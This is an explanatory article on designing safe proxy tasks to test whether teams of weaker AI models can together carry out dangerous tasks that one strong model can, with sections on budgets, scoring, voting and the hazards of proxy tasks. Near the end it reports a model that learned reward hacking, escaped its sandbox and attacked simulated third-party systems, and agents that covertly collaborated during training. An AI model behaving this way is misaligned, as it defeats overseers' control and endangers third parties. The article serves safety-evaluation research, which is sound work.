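# Choosing safe proxy tasks for testing whether dangerous AI capabilities decompose across weaker models

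## What a decomposition test measures and why it needs a stand-in task

A decomposition test compares one highly capable AI model with several weaker models on the same task. The strong model works on the whole task, while the weaker models split it into parts, work on the parts separately and pass their results to one another. In AI safety, the question is whether several weaker models can together carry out a dangerous task, such as attacking a computer network or developing a biological weapon, that one strong model can carry out alone.

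Developers usually test a new model for dangerous capabilities by itself before release. This is reasonable if a dangerous task needs a single highly capable system. But if weaker models can share the work, each may look harmless in its own test even though together they can do the task. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) found that combinations of models can accomplish harmful tasks far more often than any member does alone, and concluded that testing models individually is inadequate.

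Whether a capability decomposes also matters for threat models, the accounts of who might cause a harm and by what means. Restricting access to the few strongest models is a plausible defence if a threat needs one very capable AI, but if the work can be divided, the assessment should also cover weaker models that are already in wide circulation. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that researchers have developed most safety methods for a single powerful system. They argue, without presenting measurements, that general-purpose ability could appear first in a group of less capable agents (models that act through software tools), and they suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve. In their example, one agent coordinates work on a financial report, another searches for documents, a third extracts the figures and a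 fourth runs the calculations. That group succeeds largely because its members have different tools. A decomposition test has to give every model the same tools, or it will confuse access to tools with ability.

### What decomposability depends on

The *target capability* is the dangerous real-world ability the experimenters want to learn about. A *decomposition* is a division of a task into subtasks, with rules for passing results between them. A *weak team* is a group of weaker models, or several copies of one, working on the subtasks of a single task. *Decomposability* is the degree to which a weak team matches a stronger model on the whole task.

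How well a task decomposes depends on the task itself, the models, the budget, how the work is divided and how information passes between subtasks. For example, two mid-sized models may together complete a job that two small ones cannot. Any figure for decomposability therefore holds only for the stated conditions.

The computing budget matters because a team does more computing than one model answering once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of teams of language models. In 123 comparisons, the team beat a single model that made one attempt. In 53 of these (43%), the advantage disappeared once the single model could make several attempts and a simple rule, such as a majority vote, chose the final answer, so the benefit there was only that of extra attempts.

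"The same budget" can refer to any of six resources listed by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi: the tokens (word fragments) a model spends on reasoning, all the tokens it reads and writes, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six, so the experimenter should declare which ones to match before looking at the results. A weak model usually costs less per token than a strong one, so equal spending buys it more tokens. A task may therefore decompose when spending is matched but not when the number of tokens is matched.

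The channel is whatever passes from one subtask to the next: a short message, a long report, a shared folder of files. A narrow channel loses information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express the loss with a standard result of information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single model working on the whole task has in view, and M the message that one member of a team writes from C for the next member. Then

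I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Since M comes from C, it cannot carry more about the answer than C does. A single model that made perfect use of its context would therefore do at least as well as a model that saw only the message. Real models make imperfect use of long contexts, and there the guarantee lapses: a good summary may serve a model better than the cluttered original.

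Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require linking several facts, giving a single model and a team of models the same total reasoning-token budget. At 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% correct, a team working through ordered steps 37.6%, and a team working on separate subtasks in parallel 34.2%. At 100 tokens, the step-by-step team did better than the single model, 36.4% to 29.0%, though Tran and Kiela discount that budget as too small for any useful reasoning. Because the single model and the teams all used the same underlying model, the experiment measures how splitting the work affects accuracy but doesn't show whether weak models can replace a strong one.

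The channel also limits the size of a team. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models this limit using the length m of each message and the number W of tokens that the receiving model can read at once. A model that combines results can take in at most W/m messages, rounded down, so a window of 100,000 tokens fits 20 reports of 5,000 tokens each. Every message also adds roughly 2m tokens to an accurate budget, because one model writes it and another reads it.

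### Who divides the work, and how to score it

In a *supplied decomposition*, someone who knows the solution divides the task into subtasks in advance. In a *discovered decomposition*, the models under test must work out the subtasks themselves. The two can give very different results on the same task, because knowing how to divide a problem is often a large part of knowing how to solve it. For example, a person who has never debugged a certain kind of fault can follow a checklist for it but could not have written one.

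A supplied decomposition is still worth testing because it shows whether weaker models could carry out the work if planning were no obstacle. This matters for threats that already include an expert. If nobody involved knows the solution, only a discovered decomposition is informative.

Experimenters can also score the test in two ways. The *subtask score* is the share of subtasks that models solve when each is scored separately, usually starting from correct inputs. The *end-to-end score* is the share of whole tasks that they complete. Suppose a task has ten subtasks, and weak models always solve nine and never solve the tenth. The subtask score is 90%, but the end-to-end score is zero if the task can't be completed without the tenth. A required subtask that weaker models rarely solve is a *bottleneck step*. Even without one, small error rates compound along a chain of steps and lower the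 end-to-end score below the subtask score.

The end-to-end score matters most for judging danger, because completing most of the steps in an attack does not produce an attack. Subtask scores are useful for diagnosis because they show where the bottleneck is and still distinguish between models when every end-to-end score is near zero. They can also understate what a team can do, if it finishes the task by a route the experimenter didn't list.

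### The arms of a sound experiment

A design that can separate these effects needs at least five arms, the conditions under which the experimenter runs the same tasks.

| Arm | Source of the plan | Models that carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | The strong model | The strong model |
| Weak model alone, with the team's total budget | The weak model | The weak model |
| Weak team, human plan | A person who knows the solution | Weak models |
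| Weak team, strong plan | The strong model | Weak models |
| Weak team, weak plan | A weak model | Weak models |

The difference in performance between the strong model alone and the weak model alone is the gap that a team might close. If there is no gap, the task is too easy or too hard for both models, and the experiment cannot test decomposition.

Setting the weak team with its own plan against the weak model alone isolates the effect of dividing the work, provided that the budgets match. How many attempts the lone model should get is a matter of arithmetic. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers K agents that exchange messages over T rounds, each reading what the others wrote in the previous round. Such a run uses as many tokens as

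KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

attempts by a single model, where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the result is 20. An experimenter who allowed the lone model five attempts, one for each agent, would be giving it a quarter of the team's budget.

The team and the lone model need not have equal budgets, but which of them may have more depends on the claim. To credit the team with a gain, the lone model must have had at least as much of the matched resources. To deny the gain, it is enough that a lone model with no more resources did as well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works through an example with data from Choi and colleagues (2025), averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark. One attempt by one model was correct 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated their answers reached 71.5%. A majority vote over the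 answers those agents gave before the debate reached 74.7%. The vote used strictly less computing than the debate, so the debate's lead over a single attempt does not show a gain from teamwork. Voting suits short answers. For long ones, such as computer programs, the fair comparison is to call the model once more to read all the attempts and select or merge them.

The weak team has the same models, tools and budget whether it follows a human plan or a weak model's plan, so the difference in score is the value of knowing how to divide the task. The remaining gap between the weak team with a human plan and the strong model alone comes from execution, namely bottleneck steps that no plan removes and information lost in the channel.

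This literature contains no published experiment with all five arms on a dangerous capability, but research on harmless office, programming and science tasks gives an idea of how much it matters who writes a plan. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) gave models written guidance for 87 tasks. The parallel is loose because the guidance covers a class of problems rather than dividing a task into subtasks. Guidance curated by human contributors raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and supporting software. In three of those combinations, the models also wrote their own guidance before starting, and their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no guidance. On financial tasks, *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.366 without guidance, 0.528 with curated guidance and 0.371 with the models' own.

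Model-written plans did better in some other results. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), guidance that models extracted from earlier runs helped in 75% of the pairings and hurt in 25%. The difference may be that these models had past attempts to learn from, while the models in SkillsBench did not. If so, an experimenter who tests discovered decomposition should state whether the planner may practice on similar tasks, because a real adversary could often let it do so. More effort can sometimes replace a plan. *Learning by Doing* (2026) compares three small models at their lowest effort setting with compiled guidance against the same models at their highest setting without it. All three did better with guidance on one benchmark of business operations, but two of the three did better with extra effort on another benchmark.

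A human plan can also give away too much. In *Knowledge or Calculator?* the largest gains came where the guidance included working solvers, so the instructions already contained part of the answer. Li and colleagues rejected any guidance that contained task-specific file names, expected outputs or commands copied from the reference solution. A decomposition test needs a similar rule that lets the plan name the subtasks and the form of each result but requires the models to produce the results.

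The five arms lack a further control, in which the strong model also receives the human plan. In SkillsBench, MiniMax M3 passed 53.0% of tasks with curated guidance, slightly more than the 51.5% that GPT-5.5 passed without guidance in the same software. GPT-5.5 passed 67.3% with guidance, so guidance helped both models and the stronger one kept its lead. Without that last result, guidance would appear to have closed the whole gap.

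### Why a strong planner changes the question

Many practical systems pair a strong model that plans with cheaper models that carry out the steps. This is sensible engineering, but it fails as a test of whether a dangerous task can be divided among weaker models, because one of the models is strong. The strong model may solve the hardest part while writing the plan, leaving only routine work for the others. The threat then still depends on access to a strong model, though for less time.

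Evidence from ordinary tasks suggests that a model's strength matters most in planning. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assigned models of different strength to the roles of planner and executor on 84 everyday tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. A weak planner lowered performance more than a weak executor did. One would therefore expect a weak team with a strong plan to score well even on a task that weak models could not manage by themselves.

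If the strong-plan arm scores far above the weak-plan arm, the weak models can perform the task's steps but cannot plan the task. If it scores as well as the human-plan arm, the strong model can replace the expert as planner. Only the weak-plan arm shows what weak models can achieve without any help from a human or a stronger model.

The human-plan arm touches on *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with AI help than with ordinary tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that uplift studies include people working alone, the AI working alone and the two together, and it measures uplift as the score of people with AI divided by the score of people without it. A decomposition test instead measures what weaker models can do in place of a stronger one. If the person who supplies the plan keeps correcting it during the run, the experiment becomes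 an uplift study without the arms that an uplift study requires.

### Performance gap recovered

A single number can express how far a team closes the gap between weak and strong. *Performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

PGR = (team score − weak-alone score) / (strong-alone score − weak-alone score)

Suppose the strong model completes 60% of tasks, the weak model 10% and the weak team 45%. The team has closed 35 points of the 50-point gap between the two models, so PGR is 35/50 = 0.7. A PGR of 0 means that the team does no better than the weak model alone, and 1 means that it equals the strong model. PGR is negative if coordination makes the team do worse than the weak model alone, and above 1 if the team outperforms the strong model.

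PGR depends on the planner. If the 45% came from a human plan, and the same team of weak models reached 15% with its own plan, PGR would drop from 0.7 to 0.1. Reporting 0.7 without naming the planner would credit the weak models with the human's knowledge.

The measure comes from research on a different problem, whether humans could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained strong models on weaker models' answers, some of which were wrong, and measured how much of the strong model's full ability emerged. With GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level model as the teacher, they typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, but only about a tenth when they trained models to predict human preferences between chatbot replies. Those values are no guide to what a weak team can do, because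 the middle score in their formula belongs to a strong model with a poor teacher. The strong model may already have latent ability that a weak team lacks.

PGR becomes unstable when the strong and weak scores are close together, because it divides by the gap between them. Suppose the strong model completes 14 of 100 tasks and the weak model completes 10. A team that completes 11 tasks has a PGR of 0.25, and a team that completes 13 has a PGR of 0.75. With 100 tasks, the sampling error on a score of 10% is about three percentage points, so even the four-point gap between the strong and weak models may be noise. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid wherever the weak model outscores the strong one, and *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) uses plain accuracy instead because the variation in PGR across weak models was not informative.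 The sensible practice is to publish the three raw scores with their margins of error and to calculate PGR only where the gap clearly exceeds those margins.

PGR also doesn't show absolute success rates. It is 0.7 for the team in the example above, which completes 45% of tasks, but it is also 0.7 for a team that completes 4.5% when the strong model completes 6% and the weak one 1%. How alarming each result is depends on how many attempts an attacker could make and how much harm a single success would cause.

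### Why experimenters use stand-ins

Nobody can responsibly run the five arms on the target capability itself. A successful trial would produce a weapon or damage a real system, and even a failed one could leave behind a partly worked-out plan that shows how to divide the job among weaker models. Vaccaro and colleagues argue more generally that ethical and security concerns rule out measuring such tasks directly, so researchers have to use safer approximations.

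A *proxy task*, or stand-in, is a safer task used in place of the target capability. It should make similar demands on the models without yielding anything that would help an attacker. These aims conflict because a more faithful proxy may carry more of the hazard. *Transfer* is the extent to which a result on the proxy holds for the target capability. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on proxy tasks does not always predict what happens in practice. A decomposition test is unusually demanding in this respect, because a proxy can match the target's overall difficulty and still mislead if its difficulty is spread over many moderate steps while the target's is concentrated in one.

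Researchers mainly use three kinds of proxy task. Capture-the-flag exercises are security puzzles in which a model must find a hidden string of text by exploiting a deliberate flaw in an isolated practice system; related tasks use known software vulnerabilities. In laboratory protocol troubleshooting, a model reads a description of a harmless biology experiment that has gone wrong and must identify the error or propose a correction. Task suites for autonomous agents contain longer jobs in programming, research and computer administration that a model must finish with little or no human help.

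## Which features of a task let weaker models share the work

A proxy task is informative about decomposability only if it is hard in the same way as the target capability, which a shared subject does not guarantee. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) studied agents that operate ordinary computer applications and found that how much work they could do at once depended more on the links between steps than on the choice of application. The degree of parallelism (roughly, the number of agents busy at the same time) was about 2.2 on tasks with separable parts and stayed near 1 on tasks where each step had to wait for the last. A cookery task and a programming task with the same structure may therefore be better stand-ins for each other than two programming tasks with different structures.

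Seven features of a task affect how well a team of weaker models can share the work: how many steps depend on one another, whether one step is a bottleneck, whether anyone can check intermediate results, how much is lost when an attempt fails, how much context must pass between steps, whether the environment reacts to what the team does, and how much of the work requires practised hands-on skill.

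### Dependent steps

Two steps are dependent when the second needs the result of the first. If someone adds up a hundred numbers with a running total, one wrong line makes the final total wrong, even if the other 99 additions are done correctly. The steps in addressing a hundred envelopes are independent, so a mistake on one envelope spoils only that envelope.

Suppose a task has s dependent steps, each step succeeds with probability p, errors on different steps are unrelated, and nobody corrects them. The probability of completing the whole task is

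p^s

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000). A stronger model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes the same chain 37% of the time. On a chain of ten steps, the two models succeed 90% and 99% of the time. A proxy task much shorter than the target task therefore hides most of the gap that a team of weaker models would have to close.

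*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers some support for this picture. In its experiments, language models were given an explicit procedure for solving a long puzzle. Accuracy fell as the puzzle got longer, and an accumulation of small random errors fitted the decline better than a breakdown in reasoning did. If we count hours instead of steps, the same arithmetic gives the constant-failure-rate model of how long AI agents can work unaided.

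Success rates on real tasks are often higher than p^s because agents notice and repair their errors. *MASIF* (2026) traced how teams of agents absorb errors in intermediate steps. Leaving trivial errors aside, the agent that made the error often corrected it (20.3% of all cases) or worked around it (14.3%). Dividing the work very finely can prevent these repairs, because an agent that sees only one step cannot notice an error in an earlier one.

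### Voting on each step

A team can also reduce errors by running each step several times and choosing the most common answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) sample answers until one has appeared k more times than any other.

To see what this achieves, suppose that only two answers ever come up: the right one, with probability p on each draw, and a single wrong one, with probability 1 − p. For every sequence of draws in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror sequence, with right and wrong exchanged, in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so it also gives the overall odds of a correct result. The success probability of a step with voting is therefore

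1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. The 1,000-step chain, which almost never succeeded without voting, now succeeds about 99.9% of the time. This takes an average of only slightly more than three draws per step.

Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. At p = 0.4 and k = 3, per-step success drops from 0.40 to about 0.23, and at k = 10 it drops below 0.02. Similarly, if most people in a crowd believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a larger crowd is more likely to choose the wrong answer. These figures assume that all the wrong votes agree. If the errors are spread over many answers, a right answer with 40% of the votes can still win. Meyerson and colleagues give the condition that a correct answer is likely to come up and no incorrect answer is more likely.

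Where that condition holds, length is a surprisingly cheap obstacle. The smallest lead that gives a chain of s steps an overall success probability of t is

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

For a 95% chance of completing a million steps without error, the winning answer at each step needs a lead of 3 votes if the model errs once in 1,000 steps, 4 if it errs once in 100, and 8 if it errs once in 10. The subtasks must be short, because voting relies on identical answers and long answers rarely match exactly. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, a model that gets 99% of steps right needs more than 100 times as much computing to work on 500 steps at a time as to work on one.

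A system called MAKER applied the method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. Earlier research had found that leading models, working alone, reliably solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more. MAKER solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small model, with a lead of k = 3, and each call to the model covered one move.

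The result shows less about weak models than the number of moves suggests, because the researchers supplied the strategy. Every prompt contained the current position, the previous move, and the rule for choosing the next one. MAKER therefore corresponds to the weak team with a human plan. Meyerson and colleagues separate *execution* (carrying out clear instructions) from *insight* (discovering how to solve a problem), and present the experiment as a test of execution only. They let models divide a problem themselves only in preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers.

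MAKER also needed errors to be nearly uncorrelated, so that a mistake on one attempt at a step did not make the same mistake likely on the next. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it got no step wrong both times. To keep errors uncorrelated, the system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, on the theory that the model's reasoning had gone wrong in such cases. When software repaired badly formatted answers instead, the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong rose well above the one or two expected by chance. Even with these filters, one step took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail.

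### Bottleneck steps

A family that wants to publish a bundle of letters from 1850 can easily scan them, type them up, arrange them by date and print them, but it can't produce the book unless someone can read the old handwriting.

Take a task with 20 required steps, and suppose that a weak model succeeds at 19 of them with probability 0.99 and at the last with probability 0.02. Its mean subtask score is

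(19 × 0.99 + 0.02) / 20 = 0.94

and its end-to-end score is

0.99^19 × 0.02 = 0.017

so the model solves 94% of the subtasks and completes under 2% of the tasks. A stronger model that matches it on the 19 easy steps and succeeds at the hard one 60% of the time has a subtask score of 97% and an end-to-end score of 50%. Anyone who compared only the subtask scores would conclude that the two models were nearly interchangeable.

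Voting makes this case worse. If the wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of 3 votes makes the easy steps almost perfect but cuts success at the hard step from one in 50 to about one in 118,000.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this pattern in a puzzle far shorter than MAKER's. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places along a row, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n = 13. As in MAKER, the prompt supplied the strategy, each move was requested separately, and the model was sampled until one answer led by three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11, 16% with n = 12 and none with n = 13. On the Towers of Hanoi, the same model's error rate was at most 8% on every step, even with 12 disks and 4,095 moves. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but was consistently wrong more than half the time on a few. A chain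 of thousands of uniform steps was therefore easier to divide than a chain of fewer than 200 that included some hard ones.

The hard steps were hard because o4-mini tended to drop one piece from a long row of identical pieces when it wrote out the new position. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the pieces would make these errors rarer, but they did not test this. If they are right, the bottleneck came from the puzzle's notation rather than the puzzle itself. An experimenter who finds a bottleneck in a proxy task should therefore change the format and test again before assuming that the target task has one too.

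Two other findings suggest that a bottleneck may depend on the team as well as the task. Different models failed on mostly different steps, so a mixed team might complete steps on which several copies of one model fail. Pushkin and Abbé propose this but did not test it. They did test a coarser division of the work, in which the model looked eight moves ahead wherever its first answers disagreed. This raised o4-mini's success at n = 13 from zero to 76% but used nearly five times as many tokens.

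Some subtasks stop being an obstacle for weaker models because an ordinary program can do them. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) tested nine models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) to some of the strongest available, on 88 small exercises in editing three-dimensional scenes. A user asks for a change in plain words, and the system must identify the object, the operation and the values to use, and split requests that contain several operations. Another type of exercise, labelling, requires naming an unlabelled shape. When models did all the work, they picked the right object between 5% and 68% of the time. Gowda then had an ordinary program choose the object and operation and split the requests, passing only ambiguous cases to a model. With this change, all nine models scored 86% on choosing the operation, and eight of the nine scored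 91% on choosing the object.

As Gowda says, these scores are equal by construction, because the program had usually settled the answer before any model saw the question. They are therefore not evidence that weak models can match strong ones. The program also lowered the better models' scores. Without it, six of the nine models had chosen the right operation at least 95% of the time. The result for labelling, which the models still did themselves, is more useful for a decomposition test. The smallest model scored 67% and the two strongest 100%, with an uneven rise in between. That rise rests on only nine exercises, so one answer is worth 11 percentage points, and Gowda, the sole author, tested a single field of work. Still, labelling is a plausible bottleneck, because the program could find objects only when someone had already named them. A proxy task that provides these names when the target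 task does not would leave out the hard part.

### Checks and the cost of failure

Weaker models can share a task more easily when each step can be checked before the next one begins, as in a jigsaw, where anyone can test whether a piece fits before going on. Translating a poem is harder to share because nobody can judge from one translated line whether the whole translation will work.

When people or software can check a step, a team can use trial and error in place of voting. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

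1 − (1 − p)^n

The step with p = 0.02, which voting made hopeless, has a 90% chance of succeeding within 114 attempts. The amount of work also depends on where the checks are. With a check after every step, the weak model in the 20-step example needs an average of 50 attempts at the hard step and about 19 at the other steps combined, or 69 in all. If it can check only the finished product, it must repeat the whole chain about 60 times, or some 1,200 steps. Checks help a lone model as well as a team, so a decomposition test must provide them to both.

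Checking each part of a task does not always ensure that the final answer is right. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes search agents in which a planner splits a question into parts and an executor looks up each part in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. One question asked for a nobleman's paternal grandmother. A small planner sent the executor to find his mother when it needed his father. Every search, including this one, returned a true fact, but the final answer was wrong, so catching the error would have required checking the plan.

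Trial and error also requires that failures be cheap. MAKER could throw away suspicious answers because each one cost a single short call to a small model. A gem cutter has no such freedom, since a bad cut may ruin the stone. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that each failure ends the whole effort with probability d. The probability of eventual success is then

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

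If failures never end the effort (d = 0), a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts (p = 0.02) and one that succeeds on 60% (p = 0.6) will both eventually succeed. If one failure in ten ends the effort (d = 0.1), the stronger model still succeeds 94% of the time, but the weaker one only 17%. A practice exercise that resets after every mistake can therefore make a task look fully decomposable when the same task without resets would still depend on a strong model.

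### Context that must pass between steps

A task is easier to split among weaker models when each part can be done without information from the others. Ten gardeners can weed ten flower beds without talking to each other, but if ten proofreaders each take three chapters of a novel, they will miss that the heroine's eyes are green in chapter 2 and brown in chapter 30, because none of them reads both chapters.

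*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formal condition for when such losses occur. Splitting a task lowers quality if two situations look the same to the agent working on one subtask but call for different actions because of something in another agent's subtask. The agent acts the same way in both, so it chooses poorly in at least one. For example, a cook who can't see whether a colleague has already salted the soup doesn't know whether to add salt.

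Messages between agents lose some of this context, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls this loss a coordination tax. How much is lost depends on the content. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, written instructions could not convey answers that depended on how a web page looked, and agents that edited one shared document had to coordinate their changes. Dividing the work helped with file search, because each agent received a single file and no longer confused it with the others.

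Search questions also divide fairly well. When Cai and colleagues replaced a single agent with a planner and a separate executor, accuracy rose by 4.5 to 8.6 percentage points for every model they tried. Their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved from 20.2% to 27.9%. The largest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 37.2% as a single agent, so splitting the task closed 45% of the gap between the two models (a PGR of 0.45). This may overstate what the small model can do, because a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the team's final answers and the experiment did not match total compute.

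The most direct evidence on lost context comes from studies of people. Ought, a research organisation, studied *factored cognition*, in which people solve complex problems while each sees only a small part of the work. It wanted to learn whether a similar division of labour could help humans build and oversee advanced AI.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes one of these experiments, in which programmers worked in ten-minute turns in the autumn of 2018. Each player added to the notes and code of earlier players and passed them on. The 103 volunteers started 40 mathematical programming puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. The relay did poorly, since it spent an average of 72 minutes per puzzle and one player working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes to solve each one. Goldhaber and Evans concede that this comparison is rough.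 The players were new to the format, only 25 of the puzzles had more than five players, and nobody rigorously timed people working alone.

On one puzzle, 41 players in a row failed to fix an error in a single line of code, because ten minutes was too little time to understand both the puzzle and the program. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading them. The same participant made the most progress when the previous player had left a small, self-contained job that required no understanding of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. AI models read ten pages in seconds, so reading time does not limit them in the same way, but they still need self-contained subtasks, which are still difficult to write.

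A second experiment removed the time pressure of the relay and limited what each person could see. Ought (2020) asked an expert to read a film review and make a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and supported those with short quotations. Another expert added quotations that might refute them. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated whether it held. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

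Across 49 arguments, judges who saw only the claim were right 55% of the time, close to chance. When the full argument was divided among judges, accuracy was 69%. Both figures use cut-offs that Ought chose after seeing the results, and other cut-offs for the full argument gave accuracies from 55% to 67%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

Some of the errors arose because the necessary context was spread through the text. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations seemed to support this because they used the words "kids" and "brats" for the activists. Anyone who read the whole review would have known that the critic was mocking immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but no short quotation made this clear. A task like this is hard to divide even when everyone involved is competent and each step is easy. A proxy made of short,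 separate questions doesn't have this difficulty, whatever its subject.

### Environments that react and work done by hand

When a task's environment reacts to what the models do, a written plan goes out of date, and the models carrying out its steps must notice when it has. In chess, for example, the opponent responds to every move, so nobody can plan a whole game in advance and hand out moves 10 to 20 as a subtask. A crossword doesn't have this problem because it stays the same while someone solves it.

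Even in a passive environment, a model must sometimes react, because its first attempt may find nothing. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, the smallest executor searched only once in 99.83% of its calls, whether or not it had found the answer. A much stronger model searched again in about 40% of calls. This weakness was easy to fix. After training on examples that included cases that needed a second search, the small executor scored 41.8%, level with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the same role. An experiment that uses only untrained weak models may therefore underestimate what they could do after training on one kind of subtask. However, many of the examples came from a stronger model, so that model helped the small executor indirectly. The result is also only weak evidence about environments that change in response to what the models do, because Wikipedia does not change when it is searched.

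When a step needs hands-on skill and no robot is available, a language model can only advise the person who does the work. A recipe can tell a novice baker to knead the dough until it is ready, but bakers learn what "ready" feels like by handling dough. A strong model and a team of weak models face the same obstacle here, and if that obstacle is severe enough, there will be no difference between their results to measure. A written proxy task can show whether several weak models give advice as good as a strong model's, but because it leaves out the manual steps, it may exaggerate how much that advice affects the outcome.

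### Comparing a target with a candidate proxy

Nobody can yet calculate how well a task decomposes from a list of its features. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reports that an earlier statistical model, fitted to 180 agent configurations, explained only about 37% of the variation in performance on held-out data. Comparing the features of two tasks therefore takes judgement, and should be used alongside statistical checks of whether scores on the tasks are correlated.

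The comparison is still useful because it mostly errs by overstating what a weak team can do. A weak team will usually look more capable on a proxy than it would be on the target if the proxy has fewer dependent steps, no bottleneck, more frequent checks, retries without penalty, less need for shared context or a passive environment. If a weak team fails on such a proxy while a strong model succeeds, that is fairly good evidence that the target does not decompose either, at least for those models and that way of dividing the work. A weak team's success on the proxy is much weaker evidence that the target does decompose.

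An expert can fill in the target column of the table below without anyone attempting the task. Broad entries, such as "dozens of steps", are enough to choose a proxy, and they keep the table from becoming a partial plan.

| Feature | What to record | Target capability | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Length of the longest chain | | |
| Bottleneck step | How much harder the hardest required step is than the rest | | |
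| Checks | Share of steps with a result that someone can verify before going on | | |
| Failed attempts | Cost of each, and the chance that one ends the effort | | |
| Context | How much each step needs from the others, and whether a short message can carry it | | |
| Reaction | Whether the environment changes in response to what the models do | | |
| Hands-on skill | Share of required steps that need practised hands | | |

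## When a stand-in task is safe to run and publish

A proxy task that closely matches its target in structure can still be unsafe for any one of four reasons. Its content may teach someone a dangerous skill. The run may affect real computers, people or materials. Training a model or building software for the experiment may leave behind a more dangerous system. Publishing the decomposition may give others a method that works on the real threat.

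### Four hazards

Task materials are hazardous if a reader could learn part of the target capability from them. The answer key usually matters more than the questions because it is correct and complete. Harmless items can also become hazardous in combination. A hundred public facts about a process amount to instructions when they are arranged in the order someone would need them, and a decomposition supplied with the task arranges them that way. A specialist in the threat should therefore read the whole package, including the key, and judge what a malicious reader would gain beyond what an ordinary search would turn up. Such a reader would gain nothing from a Towers of Hanoi test, for example.

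Running the task is hazardous if the models can act on anything real. Planning deliveries for an imaginary shop teaches nobody anything dangerous, but an agent doing it with a working email account and a payment card could place real orders. To check, the experimenter lists everything the models can read, send, spend or change. The list is hard to complete because it has to include services that the models could misuse.

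Training can create a hazard even when every task is harmless. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model on 80 of the company's own reinforcement learning environments, practice tasks that reward a model for a high score. All 80 had flaws that let a model score well by cheating. Afterwards, the model broke out of its isolated environment in simulated tests, attacked simulated computers belonging to third parties and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

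Decomposition research carries its own risk because experimenters may train models to work as a team. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes rare cases in which agents that had no tools for teamwork found hidden ways to collaborate during training. OpenAI believes this behaviour came from training on tasks where agents may work together. Training a model on a single subtask can also create a risk. After such training, the small search model of Cai and colleagues matched a much larger one in the same role, and the same method applied to one step of an attack would produce a specialist model that is cheap to run. Experimenters should securely store or delete trained teams and the software that coordinates them.

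The decomposition itself is a hazard if it also works on the dangerous task that the proxy stands in for. Rules for moving disks between pegs are useless to an attacker, but a plan for attacking a practice network, with the form of each message and a check after each step, might work on a real network with little more than a change of target. The risk depends on how much of the plan someone would have to rewrite, and whether rewriting it takes expertise that an attacker lacks.

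### The conflict between transfer and safety

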